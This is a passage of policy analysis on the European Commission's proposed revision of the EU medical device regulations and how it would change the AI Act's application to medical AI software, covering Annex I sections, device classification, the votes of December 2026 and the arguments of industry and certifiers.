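On 16 December 2025, while the Digital Omnibus was still under negotiation, the Commission proposed a much larger revision of the medical device rules. Its evaluation of those rules had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing for Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Commission, 2025), numbered COM(2025) 1023, would move the MDR and its sister regulation on diagnostic tests to Section B of the list of laws in the AI Act's Annex I. AI requirements would enter the device rules through later acts.

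Within a few weeks, the Commission had thus proposed in one file to keep the AI Act directly applicable to devices and in another to end this. Because the Digital Omnibus became law first, Article 2(13) now exists, and the Commission has to prepare delegated acts under it for products that its own proposal would remove from the article's scope. Article 2(13) applies by reference to Section A laws and is not among the provisions that would still apply under Section B. If medical devices are moved to Section B, the delegated acts on them will lose their purpose, perhaps before the duties they limit have begun to apply.

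The proposal contains other changes that bear on overlaps between the two laws:

- A notified body and a manufacturer could agree on a "predetermined change control plan" where appropriate. Whatever happens to Annex I, this would give a firm basis in the MDR to the planned retraining that the MDCG currently supports only in non-binding guidance.
- Hospitals could transfer in-house devices to others if patient safety or public health justified it. A hospital that built its own lung scan reader could then pass it to a clinic without involving a notified body, so the program would stay outside the AI Act's high-risk category in both places.
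- Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration in health or public health threat. If devices stayed in Section A, the AI Act's limit of 15 days for breaches of fundamental rights obligations would then be the shorter of the two.
- The MDR would get regulatory sandboxes of its own, next to those of the AI Act. Unless authorities run them jointly, this would create a new overlap.

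### How a lower device class removes high-risk status

The European Commission also proposes changing some of the MDR's classification rules to put certain devices, including some software, in lower risk classes. For AI, this may matter more than the move to Section B, because Rule 11 currently leaves little software in class I.

A machine-learning program that suggests, from routine blood results, whether a patient with mild anaemia should take iron tablets is now in class IIa because it informs a treatment decision. If a revised Rule 11 placed it in class I, the manufacturer could certify it without a notified body and, like the fertility app, it would not be high-risk under Article 6(1). Annex III does not list it either, so the AI Act's requirements on training data, logs and human oversight would not apply to it.

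This result would be the same whichever section of Annex I lists the MDR. If devices stayed in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to the program. If they moved to Section B and lawmakers followed the machinery model, the new AI requirements in the MDR would cover only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so they would not apply to the program either. The MDR's general safety requirements and clinical evaluation would still apply, but the manufacturer would do most of the checking.

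Supporters of the change can answer that this is how the AI Act is supposed to work. Its heaviest duties apply only to risky products, and the MDR determines which products those are. They can argue that a program that can do little harm should not need the same documentation as one that looks for cancer.

The MDR's classes reflect how badly a device could hurt a patient, whereas several AI Act duties address harm that is small for each person but unevenly distributed. If the anaemia program systematically misjudged patients of one ethnic origin, few of them would suffer serious injury, so its class would stay low. Yet this is clearly the kind of bias the AI Act is meant to catch. A better solution would be to lower the class and keep a short duty to test for bias in all medical AI, including class I software.

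The lung software would probably gain little, because a classification rule that put a cancer detector in class I would be hard to defend.

### The votes of December 2026

By the autumn, the dispute had clearly moved to the MDR reform. On 30 September, as health ministers met, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned in a press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform might also take devices out of the AI Act.

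Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote on the device rules in December. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee kept most of the Commission's text and added some changes. Also on 3 December, TÜV-Verband criticised the committee for allowing exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. These accounts suggest that the committee supports taking devices at least largely out of the AI Act's direct reach.

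The committee's position does not change the law. Parliament as a whole has to support it before negotiating a final text with the Council.

Five days later, on 8 December, the health ministers in the Council agreed on a compromise drafted by Ireland, which held the rotating presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). This "general approach" is the member states' negotiating position. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* also reported the agreement.

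In May the Council insisted that devices remain under both laws. It seems to have softened that position in December, judging by *Medizinprodukte*, a statement TÜV-Verband published on the day of the agreement. The association welcomed progress in the reform but warned that the ministers' text would lower the safety requirements for AI. If that description is correct, neither institution still defends the July 2026 arrangement unchanged, and they will negotiate how far to depart from it. Section A remains the law until the negotiations end.

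### Duplicate costs and lost safeguards

The industry's main argument is that the AI Act duplicates the MDR. MedTech Europe says the MDR already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that adding the AI Act's duties "does not raise the bar" but makes compliance more complex and can delay patients' access to new technology. COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE joined it in lobbying the Commission's president and the member states, and BVMed, the German medical technology association, also complains about duplicate costs.

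This argument has some merit, particularly for small firms. The European Commission estimates that small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry, and most of these have fewer than 50 employees. A company with 30 staff cannot easily keep a specialist for each law. It also depends on the same 51 notified bodies as everyone else, and these will need time to learn a second set of requirements.

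Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a company already has one conformity assessment procedure, one notified body and one certificate. MedTech Europe's request that lawmakers avoid duplicate assessments is therefore out of date, but the rest of its complaint still holds, because the company must meet two sets of requirements that use different terms.

MedTech Europe's statements are also hard to reconcile. In the spring it praised Parliament for preserving the AI Act's safeguards and wrote that their "substance" must not be delayed. After the May agreement it argued that the same duties add nothing to the MDR. If the duties are worth carrying over into the MDR, they do add to its requirements, and the disagreement is only about which law should contain them.

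A cost estimate can show what a move to Section B would save only if it separates duplicated work from the AI Act's other requirements. COCIR's early forecast of a 30–40% rise in compliance costs covers the Act as a whole. Suppose a manufacturer spends €1 million on complying with the MDR and the AI Act adds €350,000. If €100,000 of that increase pays for describing the same processes twice and for longer audits, the move would save at most €100,000. The other €250,000 pays for bias tests, logs and data records, which a revised MDR would also require if it kept the safeguards.

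Opponents of the move fear that the safeguards would be lost. They include Health Action International, which campaigns on health policy for patients and the public, and the TIC Council, the trade body for testing and certification companies. TÜV-Verband asked in September how anyone could demand tests for AI while deleting the rules on AI. Section B would also increase the reliance on product law that Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues already criticise.

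The industry can reply that moving requirements from one law to another does not delete them, and that the machinery rules show how to move them on a fixed date. This is a good answer for manufacturers' technical duties, but it does not cover the hospital's duties, which the machinery model leaves out, or software that leaves the high-risk category because it drops to a lower device class.

The certifiers' members are paid for assessments, but this does not explain their opposition to Section B very well, because a notified body would still have to examine a class IIb cancer detector whichever law contained the AI requirements. The classification rules affect their income more directly, because each program that drops to class I is one fewer to assess. Their warnings about fewer independent checks therefore deserve more caution than their warnings about the AI requirements.

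TÜV-Verband has also proposed fewer checks and lower costs for manufacturers with proven high quality and safety, as an alternative to lowering requirements for everyone. This would link relief to evidence, unlike blanket exemptions. It would mostly help established companies, though, because a start-up with its first product has no track record.

Moving medical devices to Section B would remove more duplication than Article 2(13) can, and it is defensible on two conditions. The AI requirements would have to take effect under the MDR on the day they stopped applying under the AI Act, and lawmakers would have to provide for the hospital's duties, most simply by keeping Article 26 in force for medical devices. If a revision moved the MDR first and left the requirements to later acts without a deadline, hardly any AI requirements would apply to these devices in the meantime.

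The negotiations will run into 2027, and the AI Act's duties for devices begin on 2 August 2028. If the revision applies before then, the maker of the lung software may never have to follow Articles 8 to 15 directly. If it applies later, the company will first certify under the AI Act and then switch to new MDR rules on the same subjects. It can safely postpone work on vocabulary, templates and cross-references between the two laws until the text is final. But it should already be recording where its training data came from, how it labelled them and how well the software performs in each patient group, because both versions of the law are likely to require that evidence and much of it is difficult to reconstruct years later.
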